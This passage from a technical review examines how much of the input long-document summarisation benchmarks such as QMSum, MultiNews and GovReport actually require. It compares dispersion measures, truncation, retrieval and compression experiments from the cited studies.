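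In the published examples, the queries differ in how much of the meeting is relevant and where it lies. In a 401-turn meeting about the remote control, the summary of how features were prioritised is based on turns 343 to 390, or 12% of the turns. The annotators marked only turn 358 for the question of why the marketing representative disagreed with the industrial designer. That satisfies the rule only if the turn has more than 200 words, and the average turn in these product meetings has 11. In a Welsh committee meeting, members discussed the rise in school exclusions in turns 1 to 19 and returned to it in turns 158 to 172. To summarise that discussion, a model can ignore most of the meeting but has to connect passages more than a hundred turns apart.

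Zhong and colleagues classified 100 random queries from the QMSum test set and found that only 12 asked about the overall content of the meeting. Another 40 were about an exchange between several people, 22 about a personal opinion, 19 about a conclusion or decision, and 7 about a reason. The annotation rules required a request to summarise the whole meeting, and one for each of the 232 meetings would make up a similar share, 13% of the 1,808 queries. If every meeting had the maximum of two general queries, the share would be 26%, but some of those could ask only what one person said.

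#### Locate, then summarise

Zhong and colleagues split the task in two because most of the models available to them couldn't read a full transcript. In their locate-then-summarize method, one model selects the relevant turns and a second writes a summary from them.

The first model, the locator, uses BERT, an older language model, to convert the words of each turn into vectors, and condenses them into one vector for the turn. It adds a vector for the speaker, compares the result with a vector for the query, and gives the turn a score. The highest-scoring turns, up to a sixth of the transcript, go to the summariser along with the query. Zhong and colleagues tried three summarisers, PGNet, BART and HMNet. The table gives their ROUGE-L scores with and without the locator, and with the passages the annotators had marked.

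| Summariser | No locator | Turns chosen by the locator | Passages marked by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGNet | 25.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 |
| BART | 25.5 | 28.2 | 28.6 |
| HMNet | not reported | 28.2 | 31.3 |

The highest score came from a model that received only the marked passages. This is strong evidence that a model doesn't need to read the whole meeting to write most QMSum summaries, provided that the right part has been found. It doesn't show that the rest of the transcript makes the summaries worse, because the first two columns compare a selected part of the meeting with a truncated one. PGNet and BART cut their input to 2,048 tokens, so without the locator they lost most of an average transcript. Zhong and colleagues give no score for HMNet without the locator.

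The relevant passages were harder to find than the wording of the queries might suggest. Zhong and colleagues used ROUGE-L recall to measure how much of the text in the marked passages also occurred in the turns each method selected. When each method could select a sixth of the transcript, their locator scored 72.5. Random selection still scored 58.9, because people in meetings repeat themselves a lot. Selecting the turns whose BERT vectors were most similar to the query's did worse than random selection, scoring 56.0.

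This casts some doubt on Goldman and colleagues' classification of QMSum as low dispersion. Even when a query names its subject, people in a meeting often discuss that subject without naming it. Zhong and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difference between meeting transcripts and the text on which BERT was trained, and current retrieval models may well do better. But the summarisers also seem to have had difficulty finding the right material, since 31 of a sample of 100 generated summaries had nothing to do with the query.

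Human judges gave queries about the whole meeting the lowest average score for the difficulty of organising the content, 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 3, since a writer can simply follow the order of the meeting. BART's ROUGE-L score was also highest on these queries, at 30.9, and lowest on queries about reasons, at 24.9. The difference may be partly chance, as there were only 12 and 7 queries of these types. But if needing more of the input made a summary harder to write, one would expect BART to score lower on queries about the whole meeting.

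About one QMSum query in eight is therefore a global task. The others require a model to find a discussion, sometimes in several places, and summarise it. This is more than most QA items require, but a model's average score on QMSum still mainly reflects how well it finds and summarises parts of meetings.

### MultiNews

In *Multi-News*, Fabbri, Li and colleagues (2019) took the summaries from newser.com, whose editors summarise news stories and link to the articles they used. They recovered those articles through the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and kept 56,216 clusters of two to ten articles. An average cluster contains 2,103 words and its summary 264, so the summary is about one-eighth as long as its sources, compared with about 1/17 for GovReport and 1/130 for QMSum. A MultiNews summary can therefore include a larger share of the source content, and the summariser has less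 to compare and leave out.

In the MultiNews training set, 53% of clusters contain two articles, 28% contain three and 19% contain four or more. *Topic-Guided Abstractive Multi-Document Summarization* (2021) notes that nearly half of the summaries have at least three source articles and infers that the dataset demands a strong ability to process several sources, but this follows only if the articles contribute different information.

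In an example from Fabbri and colleagues, three articles cover the arrest in Vancouver of Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei. Two state that she was arrested and the third implies it. Only one mentions that the United States wanted her extradited, and only one gives the Chinese government's reaction. The summary includes all of this. A model could get the arrest from almost any of the articles, but it would need particular ones for the other two facts.

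#### How many articles a summary needs

Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022), in *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, measured how common each situation is. They began with nine MultiNews clusters of four articles each, in which human annotators had matched every proposition (a short statement of a single fact) in the summary to propositions in the articles. *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment* (2020), which introduced this kind of matching, argues that whole sentences are too coarse to match because they usually include material with no counterpart in the other text. One article was enough to cover 70% of the summary propositions, and two were enough to cover 95%.

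Nine clusters are a small sample, so Wolhandler and colleagues automated the procedure. A program extracts the propositions from the summary and the articles, and a trained model decides which ones match. Let $s(D^*, S)$ be the number of propositions in the summary $S$ that match something in a set of articles $D^*$. The relative coverage of that set is

$$\text{cov}(D^*) = \frac{s(D^*, S)}{s(D, S)}$$

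where $D$ is the whole cluster. Dividing by $s(D, S)$ removes summary propositions that match nothing in any article. The program picks the article with the highest coverage, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. If $\text{cov}_k$ is the coverage after $k$ articles, the dispersion score is

$$\text{AAC} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{n} (1 - \text{cov}_k)$$

for a cluster of $n$ articles. AAC stands for "area above the curve", and the published scores appear to be multiplied by 100. A score of zero means that one article covers everything.

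MultiNews scored 1.8, while the DUC datasets, which come from older summarisation contests, scored between 6.6 and 16.5. A score of 1.8 means that the terms $1 - \text{cov}_k$ sum to 0.18 on average. The first term can't be larger than the sum, so the best single article covers at least 82% of the matched content in an average cluster.

Part of the gap between the datasets comes from the number of articles. The score is highest when each of the $n$ articles supplies an equal, separate share of the summary, which makes the sum $(n-1)/2$. For the average MultiNews cluster of 2.8 articles, the maximum score is 9, and the actual score of 1.8 is 20% of that. For the DUC collections, with 25 articles per topic, the maximum is 120, and the actual score of 16.5 is about 14% of that. Wolhandler and colleagues deliberately did not adjust for this, because they wanted to know how many texts a system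 has to combine. By that standard, MultiNews is a weak test of combining sources, but this doesn't quite mean that its summaries need only a small part of the text. One article out of 2.8 is more than a third of the input, whereas the sentences behind a GovReport summary may be only 5% of the report.

Wolhandler and colleagues tested whether the extra articles helped a model. They trained PRIMERA, a multi-document summarisation model, with three different inputs: all the articles in a cluster, the one with the highest coverage, or the best two. On MultiNews, the ROUGE-2 scores were 19.4, 19.5 and 19.6 respectively, so leaving out the other articles did not lower the score. On DUC, the score fell from 8.7 with all the articles to 7.0 with one.

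The program in this experiment chose the best article by comparing the articles with the reference summary, which a real system wouldn't have. Without that summary, a system might have to read the whole cluster to find out which article to use. The result shows that one article contains the content of a MultiNews summary, but it doesn't show how well a model would do with an article chosen at random.

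Repetition determines much of the answer. Suppose that $r$ of the $n$ articles in a cluster report a fact. A model that reads $k$ articles chosen at random misses the fact with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = \binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that reads two of the four articles in a cluster has a 50% chance of missing a fact that only one article contains. If two articles contain the fact, the chance is 17%, and if three do, it is zero. Wolhandler and colleagues point out that the most important information is also the most likely to appear in many articles. An editor who selects the main facts of a story therefore tends to select those that a model would find even if it read only some of the articles.

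This also weakens Goldman and colleagues' case for placing MultiNews under high dispersion. By their definition, information is harder to find when it appears in only a few places, but the main facts of a news story appear in most of the coverage. A single report can also repeat information in its introduction and conclusions, but the articles in a cluster are separate accounts of the same event, so each has to include the basic story.

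The measure is based on matching each proposition in the summary to single propositions in the articles that support it, so it can't properly trace a statement that follows only from several articles together. Wolhandler and colleagues found this problem with medical studies, where a summary may say that the evidence conflicts even though no individual study says so. They consider it less common in news. Where it does occur, the scores understate how much a summary depends on several articles.

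#### Articles that contribute nothing

Some of the articles in MultiNews are irrelevant to their summaries. Choi, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-News+*, had five instances of GPT-3.5 read each summary with its articles and vote on which articles were relevant. They classed 27,052 of the 153,091 articles, or 18%, as contributing nothing to the summary. In one cluster about a malaria vaccine, two of the three texts were notices from a web archive describing how it collects pages. A model could ignore such texts without making its summary worse. When a cluster of two contains one of them, the task is to summarise a single article.

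In 379 clusters, GPT-3.5 found no relevant article. Choi and colleagues checked these by hand and agreed in 356 cases. A model can't write a good summary from irrelevant articles, so a poor score on these clusters doesn't show how well it used the input. The 18% figure is less certain, since the human check covered only these 379 clusters and GPT-3.5 is an old model.

Duplicates are another problem, because news sites often publish the same agency story and two articles in a cluster can be nearly identical. *An Unsupervised Masking Objective for Abstractive Multi-Document News Summarization* (2022) describes a cleaning step that finds and removes these copies by looking for shared runs of four words. The step also removes very short articles and pages containing only links. It reduced the number of training clusters from about 45,000 to 42,000.

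### A common measure of spread

The evidence so far comes from a different kind of count for each dataset. *SCROLLS* applies one measure to several datasets, including GovReport and QMSum but not MultiNews. It takes every bigram in a summary or answer, finds the place where it first occurs in the input, and calculates the standard deviation of these positions. If $n$ bigrams occur in the input and $p_i$ is the position of bigram $i$, counted in words, the spread is

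$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - \bar{p})^2}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average position. Suppose that four bigrams from a summary of the bridge report first occur at words 500, 1,000, 8,000 and 8,500. Their average position is 4,500 and their spread is about 3,760 words. An answer copied from one sentence would have a spread of only a few words.

For the three summarisation datasets in the benchmark (GovReport, QMSum and a collection of television scripts), the spread was much larger than for CNN/DM and, on average, 1.5 to 2 times as large as for arXiv. The QA results give less support to a simple division between summarisation and QA. In SQuAD and Natural Questions, two popular datasets with short answers, the bigrams of an answer were typically within five words of each other. In the QA datasets that *SCROLLS* includes, they were usually hundreds of words apart.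 In NarrativeQA, which is also in LongBench, the bigrams were close together in many items and extremely far apart in a substantial minority. Its annotators wrote the questions from summaries of books and films without using the full texts, so there was no guarantee that a single passage would contain the answer.

These numbers depend heavily on the length of the input. If the positions are evenly distributed over a text of $L$ words, the standard deviation is

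$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.29\,L$$

so a text that is 1.5 times as long will have 1.5 times the spread, even if the layout is the same. GovReport documents are about 1.5 times as long as arXiv papers, and QMSum meetings are too. Length alone could therefore explain much of their lead over arXiv. The same formula gives only about 600 words for MultiNews, against 2,700 for GovReport, and no summary of an average MultiNews cluster could have a spread of more than half its length, or about 1,050 words.

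The measure can also count common phrases as evidence. In the meeting about the remote control, the summary of the discussion on features begins with "User Interface Designer". The annotators marked turns 343 to 390 as relevant, but the phrase first occurs at turn 0, as the label of the first speaker. The calculation treats this as content from the start of the meeting, so the summary seems to draw on material more than 300 turns apart, although its evidence is in one place. For QMSum, the annotators' marks are a better guide than the bigrams. The same error can affect short QA answers, since one common phrase can account for a large part of the spread.

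GovReport has no such marks, so the evidence for it comes from word counts. These consistently indicate that the content of its summaries extends into the later parts of the reports, but they don't measure how much worse a model's summaries would be without those parts. The table compares the three datasets using average lengths for the full datasets, which differ slightly from those for the items in LongBench.

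| | GovReport | QMSum | MultiNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of summaries | 19,466 | 1,808 | 56,216 |
| Words in the input | 9,409 | 9,070 | 2,103 |
| Words in the summary | 553 | 70 | 264 |
| Spread if content were perfectly even, in words | 2,700 | 2,600 | 600 |
| Evidence on where the content lies | More than 18% of new summary bigrams appear in the second half | 12 of 100 sampled queries concern the whole meeting | One article covers 70% of the summary and two cover 95%, in nine clusters of four |

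## What happens when part of the input is withheld

Word counts can show where in a document the content of its reference summary lies. To find out how much a model depends on that content, researchers have to withhold part of the input and score the output. A model should do worse with less of the document if the task is global, while a few well-chosen passages should be enough if it is local.

This reasoning requires passages chosen for the task, and truncation ignores the task. Suppose truncation leaves a share $f$ of a document, every fact the model needs appears once, and the facts are equally likely to be anywhere. A question that requires $h$ facts from different places then remains answerable with a probability of about

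$$P(\text{answerable}) \approx f^h$$

while a summary keeps, on average, the share $f$ of the facts it should contain. A model that receives a third of the bridge report can answer about 33% of questions that need one fact and 11% of questions that need two. Its summaries can include about 33% of what they should. So on average truncation harms single-fact questions as much as summaries, and it harms multi-step questions most. A lower score after truncation means that the missing text contained something useful, but it doesn't make the task global.

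Retrieval is a better test because it selects passages to suit the query, although a request for a summary gives it little to search for. If retrieval preserves QA scores but lowers summarisation scores, that supports the distinction Bai and colleagues drew. If it preserves both, either the summaries need less of the document than expected or the scores don't reflect what the summaries lost.

### Reading more of a GovReport document

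In 2021, summarisation models often processed only the beginning of a long report. Huang and colleagues trained versions of BART on GovReport and gave each one the longest input that fitted in memory. With standard attention, the limit was 1,024 tokens, or about 8% of an average report. Standard attention relates every token to every other, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much memory for this step.

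To let the model read more of each report, Huang and colleagues used kinds of attention that need less computation. The version with the longest input combined two of them. Sinkhorn attention divides the report into blocks, and each token attends only to its own block and one other, which the model learns to select. Hepos, which Huang and colleagues developed, applies when the model draws on the report to write the summary. Each attention head (one of several components that weigh the input in parallel) attends only to tokens at regular intervals, for example every fourth one. The heads start at different tokens, so together they cover the whole text.

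This version could read 10,240 tokens, about 80% of an average report. Its ROUGE-1 score was 56.86, compared with 52.83 for standard attention with 1,024 tokens. The two differ in both input length and attention method, but Huang and colleagues also tested every method on reports cut to 1,024 tokens, so each method's score on longer input can be compared with its own score at 1,024.

| Attention method | ROUGE-1 with 1,024 tokens | ROUGE-1 with longer input | Longer input, in tokens |
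|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.83 | did not fit in memory | – |
| Sinkhorn with Hepos | 51.34 | 56.86 | 10,240 |
| Sinkhorn | 53.00 | 55.45 | 5,120 |
| LSH (groups similar tokens) | 51.95 | 54.75 | 4,096 |
| Stride (nearby tokens and every *n*th token) | 51.53 | 54.29 | 4,096 |
| Linformer (condenses the input) | 50.70 | 44.84 | 3,072 |

Four of the five more efficient methods scored higher with more text, while Linformer lost almost six points with three times as much. With 1,024 tokens, Sinkhorn with Hepos scored 1.5 points below standard attention, so the change of method probably doesn't explain its 4-point gain, and the longer input may have been worth 5.5 points.

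Huang and colleagues also tested a single model, the version built for 10,240 tokens, on reports cut at different lengths. ROUGE-2 rose consistently with the amount of text. The model may have handled shortened reports badly because it was trained on long ones, which would exaggerate the rise. Still, both comparisons suggest that the later parts of a GovReport document contribute to its summary.

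Reading more of the document raises the score only modestly, however. When Sinkhorn with Hepos read 8% of an average report, it reached 90% of the ROUGE-1 score that it reached with 80%. This is probably partly because GovReport documents open with a lot of important information. ROUGE also tends to reward words that any summary of an audit would contain, which may explain some of the result too.

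Human judges also noticed a difference. Two fluent English speakers rated summaries of 50 reports from 1 to 5 for how much important information they contained, and marked sentences with invented content.

| Input, in tokens | Informativeness | Sentences with invented content |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.29 | 15.2% |
| 5,120 | 3.32 | 11.0% |
| 10,240 | 3.53 | 11.5% |

Increasing the input fivefold, to 5,120 tokens, raised the informativeness rating only from 3.29 to 3.32. Most of the improvement came when the input was then doubled to 10,240 tokens. This is what one would expect if the missing content was late in the reports, and the gains were clearest for the GAO's recommendations, which often come near the end. With only 50 reports, though, the first increase could easily be chance, and so could part of the second.

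The invented sentences are a less obvious result of truncation. BART learned from experts' summaries of complete reports, so its training rewarded it for writing recommendations even when its input stopped before them. Huang and colleagues found that the model with the short input tended to make up numbers in particular. A summary of the first pages of the bridge report could therefore contain a recommendation that the auditor never made.

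Truncation had a larger effect in the same experiment on medical papers from PubMed. With the longer input, informativeness rose from 3.27 to 4.18 and invented content fell from 20.1% of sentences to 3.5%, even though the first 1,024 tokens cover about a quarter of an average paper. An abstract normally needs the results and conclusions, which come late in a paper, while most GAO summaries contain no recommendations. How much a summary loses to truncation therefore depends on the conventions of the genre and on the document's length.

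### A longer context window in LongBench

Bai and colleagues tested the standard version of ChatGLM2-6B, a Chinese open model from 2023, and a version with a window of 32,000 tokens. The longer window raised the average score on single-document QA from 25.6 to 37.6, on multi-document QA from 16.2 to 34.7, and on summarisation from 21.0 to 24.8. These averages include Chinese datasets, but the table lists only the English ones, ordered by approximate input length.

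| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Standard version | 32,000-token version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews | Summarisation | 2,800 | 25.2 | 26.5 | 1.3 |
| Qasper | QA | 4,800 | 22.5 | 31.5 | 9.0 |
| MultiFieldQA-en | QA | 6,100 | 35.0 | 46.2 | 11.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | QA | 6,500 | 20.1 | 34.0 | 13.9 |
| GovReport | Summarisation | 11,600 | 23.2 | 32.4 | 9.2 |
| HotpotQA | QA | 12,200 | 22.4 | 45.1 | 22.7 |
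| QMSum | Summarisation, with a query | 14,200 | 21.1 | 24.0 | 2.9 |
| MuSiQue | QA | 15,000 | 6.1 | 21.9 | 15.8 |
| NarrativeQA | QA | 24,500 | 11.8 | 21.1 | 9.3 |

A gain from a longer window is not a reliable sign of a global task. By that measure, GovReport looks like a global task, QMSum much less so, and MultiNews hardly at all. But every QA dataset gained at least nine points, and HotpotQA, with inputs about as long as GovReport's, gained more than twice as much as GovReport. That would make HotpotQA the most global dataset in the table, although its questions need only two paragraphs. Its gain fits the formula $f^h$ better, since losing either paragraph can make a question unanswerable.

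The longer version was also trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, which may have taught it to use any long text better, including texts that the standard version could already accept. *L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023), another benchmark for long inputs, describes a version of ChatGLM2-6B fine-tuned on dialogues with a window of 8,000 tokens. If Bai and colleagues used a similar limit, most Qasper papers would have fitted into the standard version whole, yet the Qasper score rose by nine points. The extra training probably accounts for much of that rise and could account for part of the GovReport gain too.

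Bai and colleagues truncated inputs that were too long by cutting out the middle, so a shortened GovReport document kept its introduction and ending. This cut harms summaries less than the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which removed everything after a certain point. With an 8,000-token limit, an average report would lose only the middle 30%.

MultiNews scores barely changed because the average cluster, at about 2,800 tokens, was short enough that neither version needed to discard any text. Even if the standard version had lost some text, the score might not have changed much, since one article usually covers most of the summary. MultiNews scores also leave little room for improvement, ranging only from 22.8 to 27.2 across all eight models in LongBench, compared with 16.7 to 43.3 for Qasper. The result is therefore very weak evidence on whether summarising news is a global task.

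Bai and colleagues ran a cleaner test, limiting the same model to 4,000 tokens of input, then 8,000, then its maximum. GPT-3.5 and the longer ChatGLM2 both scored higher with more text. The researchers take this to confirm that LongBench requires long inputs. However, they averaged the scores over all task types, so the results don't show whether summarisation and QA were affected differently.

### Retrieved passages in place of the document

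GPT-3.5 did almost as well on LongBench's QA datasets when it was given only retrieved passages instead of full documents. Bai and colleagues replaced each document with seven retrieved chunks of 200 words, at most 1,400 words in total, and the model's average score fell from 40.7 to 39.9.

Some of that 98% didn't depend on the documents at all. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues asked the questions without any document, and GPT-3.5 still averaged about 17, with 31.7 on HotpotQA. The questions there come from Wikipedia, which the model had probably seen in training. If $s_0$ is the score without a document, $s_R$ the score with retrieval and $s_D$ the score with the full document, the share of the document's contribution that retrieval preserves is

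$$\frac{s_R - s_0}{s_D - s_0} = \frac{39.9 - 17.1}{40.7 - 17.1} \approx 97\%$$

So the correction hardly matters here, but the choice of passages matters much more. With BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, GPT-3.5 received the same amount of text but averaged only 30.3, and the preserved share fell to 56%. Results also varied by dataset. With the better retriever, the score rose from 37.7 to 44.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA but fell from 43.3 to 38.1 on Qasper, where some answers may depend on more of the paper.

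The contrast between truncation and retrieval is clearest in Llama2-7B-chat, whose window held 4,000 tokens. On HotpotQA it scored 25.5 without any documents and 25.4 with truncated ones, so the truncated documents did not help. With seven retrieved chunks, which contain less text than its window could hold, it scored 34.7. On MuSiQue, the corresponding scores were 9.8, 9.4 and 17.3. This pattern is expected of a local task, since the model could use the evidence but truncation had often removed at least part of it.

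An and colleagues tested retrieval on summarisation, which Bai and colleagues did not. They compared a version of GPT-3.5 that could read 16,000 tokens with a 4,000-token version that received four retrieved chunks of about 1,000 tokens each. They told the models how many words the reference summary had so that differences in length wouldn't distort the scores. The table shows ROUGE-1 followed by ROUGE-L.

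| Dataset | Source texts | Retrieved share of an average input | Full input | Retrieval by meaning | Retrieval by BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 13 | 53% | 45.9 / 23.6 | 45.0 / 20.8 | 44.6 / 21.5 |
| MultiNews | 11 | 55% | 35.3 / 16.1 | 35.7 / 15.4 | 38.4 / 16.8 |
| QMSum | 20 | 24% | 30.2 / 19.3 | 31.9 / 20.8 | 31.4 / 20.7 |

An and colleagues conclude that retrieval gives "similar or even superior results" for summarisation. This is true of QMSum, where both retrievers did better than the full input. That result is surprising because they had deliberately selected meetings and queries that retrieval couldn't easily handle. On MultiNews, only BM25 clearly did better than the full input. On GovReport, the full input scored higher, by about one point on ROUGE-1 and two to three on ROUGE-L. The order of the three datasets matches the evidence on where their content lies, with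 GovReport the hardest to summarise from selected passages.

Their explanation is that a retriever may find paragraphs that resemble summaries. A request to summarise the bridge report may well be similar to a paragraph that begins "In summary, we found". A 1,000-token chunk would also include the text around that paragraph, and perhaps with it most of the auditor's conclusions. If so, retrieval works on GovReport because the auditor has already done the comparison and integration, and it would work less well on a document without such summary paragraphs.

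These results could have other explanations. For GovReport and MultiNews, the four chunks made up more than half of an average input, so An and colleagues withheld fairly little. The two versions of GPT-3.5 also differed in more than their context windows, and An and colleagues thought the one with the shorter window was better at following instructions. The samples of 13 reports and 11 news clusters are also too small for a one-point difference to be meaningful.

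The full input did better under a different kind of scoring. An and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to 96 questions from several QA and summarisation tasks with those from the 16,000-token version, where a score of 50 would mean equal quality. The short-context version scored 46.8 with retrieval by meaning, 44.0 with BM25, and 39.8 with a truncated document. GPT-4 saw the reference answers but not the documents. The scores aren't broken down by task, but they suggest that retrieval recovers only part of what truncation loses.

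In *L-Eval*, some models wrote better GovReport summaries, as measured by ROUGE, when they received less of the report. ChatGLM2-6B's ROUGE-1 score fell from 45.2 with the first 2,000 tokens to 40.6 with 8,000, and the score of XGen-7B, another open model, fell from 45.1 to 40.2. LongChat-7B's score instead rose from 43.6 with 2,000 tokens to 47.2 with 16,000. The two drops are more likely to reflect trouble with long inputs than a lack of useful text after the opening. An and colleagues found that models with artificially extended context windows lost track of their instructions and produced unusable answers much more often on texts above 4,000 tokens. The effect of withholding text therefore depends on both how useful the text is and how much the added length hurts the model, and with weak models the harm can outweigh the benefit.

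### Replacing the text with summaries of its parts

Bai and colleagues also tested a simple form of summarising in pieces, in which each model briefly summarised every chunk and then wrote the final summary from those summaries. ROUGE-L fell sharply on all three English datasets.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5, full text | GPT-3.5, chunk summaries | ChatGLM2-6B-32k, full text | ChatGLM2-6B-32k, chunk summaries |
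|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 29.5 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 17.6 |
| QMSum | 23.4 | 16.6 | 24.0 | 15.9 |
| MultiNews | 26.7 | 17.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |

GPT-3.5's score fell by 39% on GovReport and 33% on MultiNews, probably because of the chunk summaries themselves. The drop on MultiNews makes it doubtful that the cause was the lack of the full original text, because MultiNews summaries depend little on connections between distant passages. The chunk summaries were short, models wrote them without information about what the final summary would need, and they replaced the source's wording. The change in wording matters a great deal for GovReport, where the reference summaries copy most of their wording from the report. A model given only a paraphrase can't reproduce that wording, even if it has all the facts.

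In Xu and colleagues' terms for chunked systems, this loss would come from mistakes in the notes, not from the task itself. They found that chunking did little harm to summarisation on much longer inputs. Even poor notes can help when a model has enough difficulty reading the whole text. Bai and colleagues also report that chunk summaries raised GPT-3.5's score from 16.0 to 19.7 on one dataset, a collection of long Chinese meetings called VCSUM. They attribute the gain to the greater length of the meetings.

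### Retrieval with newer models

The models in these experiments are now obsolete, but Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization*, did not find that later models gain more from the full input when writing summaries with a query. They used SummHay, a set of 92 summarisation tasks. Each task has a query and typically about 100 articles or conversations, totalling roughly 118,000 tokens. The reference summaries average 185 words.

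Their system ranks whole documents by similarity to the query and selects the highest-ranked ones until it reaches a length limit. To choose the limit, they had several large models summarise the full input for a quarter of the tasks. They used the most typical of these summaries as provisional references, tried limits from 8,000 to 80,000 tokens, and kept the shortest limit whose score was close to the best. The final score estimates how many individual facts a summary shares with the reference, so it depends less on exact wording than ROUGE does.

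SummHay used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to generate its references, which are the points a summary should contain, and then to generate documents based on those points.

Retrieval beat the full input for all 18 models that Pratapa and Mitamura tested. With the smaller of their two retrievers, Qwen-2.5 72B rose from 32.5 to 36.3 and Llama-3.3 70B from 31.9 to 35.9. Models trained specifically for very long inputs gained less. A version of Qwen-2.5 14B with a million-token window, for example, rose from 35.6 to 37.4. In the full input, the documents that retrieval left out seem to have lowered scores more than they raised them, which fits Liu's finding that competing material draws attention away from the evidence.

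This is good evidence that a model can write a query-focused summary from part of a collection, even a large one. The evidence doesn't cover summaries of everything in the 100 documents, because the retriever used the query to select text. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones may be less easily distracted.

A query doesn't guarantee that retrieval will work, though. Sonali, Varshney and Ekbal (2026), in *RESUM*, tested four retrieval methods on QMSum and on SQuALITY, a dataset of questions about short stories with summaries as answers. On QMSum, retrieval gave ROUGE-1 scores of 0.28 to 0.30, while models given the full transcript without special training scored 0.17 to 0.31. On SQuALITY, retrieval scored 0.14 to 0.17, about half the 0.26 to 0.35 scored by models given the full story. Sonali and colleagues don't name the model that wrote the summaries from retrieved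 passages, so part of the gap could come from using a weaker model. But the same retrieval methods did comparatively well on QMSum, so the type of text is a plausible cause. A meeting often deals with a subject in one stretch, whereas the answer to a question about a character's motives may depend on passages throughout a story that never mention the motive.

Their own system did better than either approach, scoring 0.38 on QMSum and 0.44 on SQuALITY. One model reads the whole transcript and plans where to look, a second selects passages, a third writes the summary from those passages alone, and a fourth checks the result and can send it back. The system reads all of the input even though the model that writes the summary sees only part of it.

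### Compression with and without the question

The same distinction between the writer and the system matters for methods that compress a prompt. In *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-Flash correctly answered 72.6% of questions about documents averaging 15,190 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each document with its question and wrote a summary for that question, without seeing the correct answer. The summaries averaged 460 tokens, about 3% of the document length. When Qwen3.5-Flash read only these summaries, it answered 93.0% of the questions correctly.

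A summary 3% as long as the original was more than enough to answer these questions. But Claude had to read the full document to write the summary, and since it had the question, it may often have worked out the answer itself. The score therefore reflects both how well Claude read the document and how little text the questions require.

Xia and colleagues avoided this problem in another part of the experiment by having Qwen3.5-Flash write the summary itself and then answer from the document and summary together. With summaries of about 1,040 tokens, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 85.9%. With summaries of only 140 tokens, it fell slightly, to 69.3%. The longer summaries contained no information that wasn't already in the document, so many of the model's original mistakes must have come from failing to find or combine the evidence. A good summary can therefore help a model answer questions about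 a document even when the model has the full text.

When there is no question, a compression program needs some other way to decide what to keep. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Structure*, describe one that selects whole sentences and by default keeps 30% of the tokens. It turns each sentence $i$ into a vector $e_i$. With a query $e_q$, it measures relevance as the similarity between the two vectors. Without one, it uses the average of all $N$ sentences in place of the query:

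$$S_{\text{task}}(i) = \cos(e_i, \bar{e}), \qquad \bar{e} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} e_j$$

Relevance makes up 45% of a sentence's score. Another 30% depends on how typical the sentence is of its topic, 20% on whether it connects different topics, and 5% on whether it belongs to a small group of mutually related sentences. The program then adds sentences in order of score and skips any nearly identical to one it has already chosen.

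This is a practical answer to the problem that "summarise this report" names no subject. It also agrees with Peyrard's account of importance, since $\bar{e}$ depends on every sentence in the document. The language model reads 30% of the text, but only after a simpler program has processed all of it. A good summary from such a system would show that a model can write from a selection, but not that the selection could be made without the rest of the document. In the bridge report, most sentences concern inspections and staffing, so the average might give the agency's letter a low relevance score, although every good summary should mention it. The part of the score that rewards sentences typical of each topic may compensate for this.

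Unlike the experiments above, one in *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares QA and summarisation at the same level of compression. When a model reads a text, it computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache for later use. Li and colleagues treat these vectors as a signal that varies along the text. They separate slow changes over long stretches from rapid changes between neighbouring tokens, and rank each token by the strength of the slow part. In one test, they kept the top 15% of tokens and discarded the rest before the model processed the prompt.

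When Li and colleagues discarded all but the top 15% of tokens, performance held up relatively well on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations with short summaries, but dropped markedly on the question-answering datasets 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. They explain that summarising mainly requires the overall meaning, while the questions require precise details and several pieces of evidence. When they instead kept the other 85% of tokens in their stored form and recomputed only the top 15%, results on all three datasets stayed close to those of full processing, so the discarded tokens had contained information that the question-answering tasks needed.

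This looks like the reverse of the usual claim, since question answering, supposedly the local task, suffered more from losing most of the input. This is probably because the ranking ignores the question. Without a question about inspectors, a program has no basis for keeping the sentence with the number 214, and a model will fail a two-step question if either piece of evidence is missing. A summary depends on the prominent content of a text, which a general ranking tends to keep. With a retriever that used the question, GPT-3.5 lost only 2% of its QA score in LongBench. Which task loses more can therefore depend on whether the input is compressed before or after the question arrives.

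This one comparison is too little to generalise from. SAMSum conversations are short, and LongBench uses the dataset as a few-shot task, so most of the input is other conversations with their summaries. If Li and colleagues used it in a similar form, many of the discarded tokens came from these examples rather than from the conversation the model had to summarise. They also didn't test GovReport, where a ranking that favours prominent content would have to keep material from across a whole report.

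## Which parts of the input models use when they summarise

Withholding part of a document shows how a model performs without it, but not which parts the model uses when it has the whole document. A model could receive a whole report on a bridge and still write its summary mainly from the introduction and the recommendations. Researchers use the term position bias when a model relies more on some parts of its input, often the start and end, than on others.

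### Position bias in question answering

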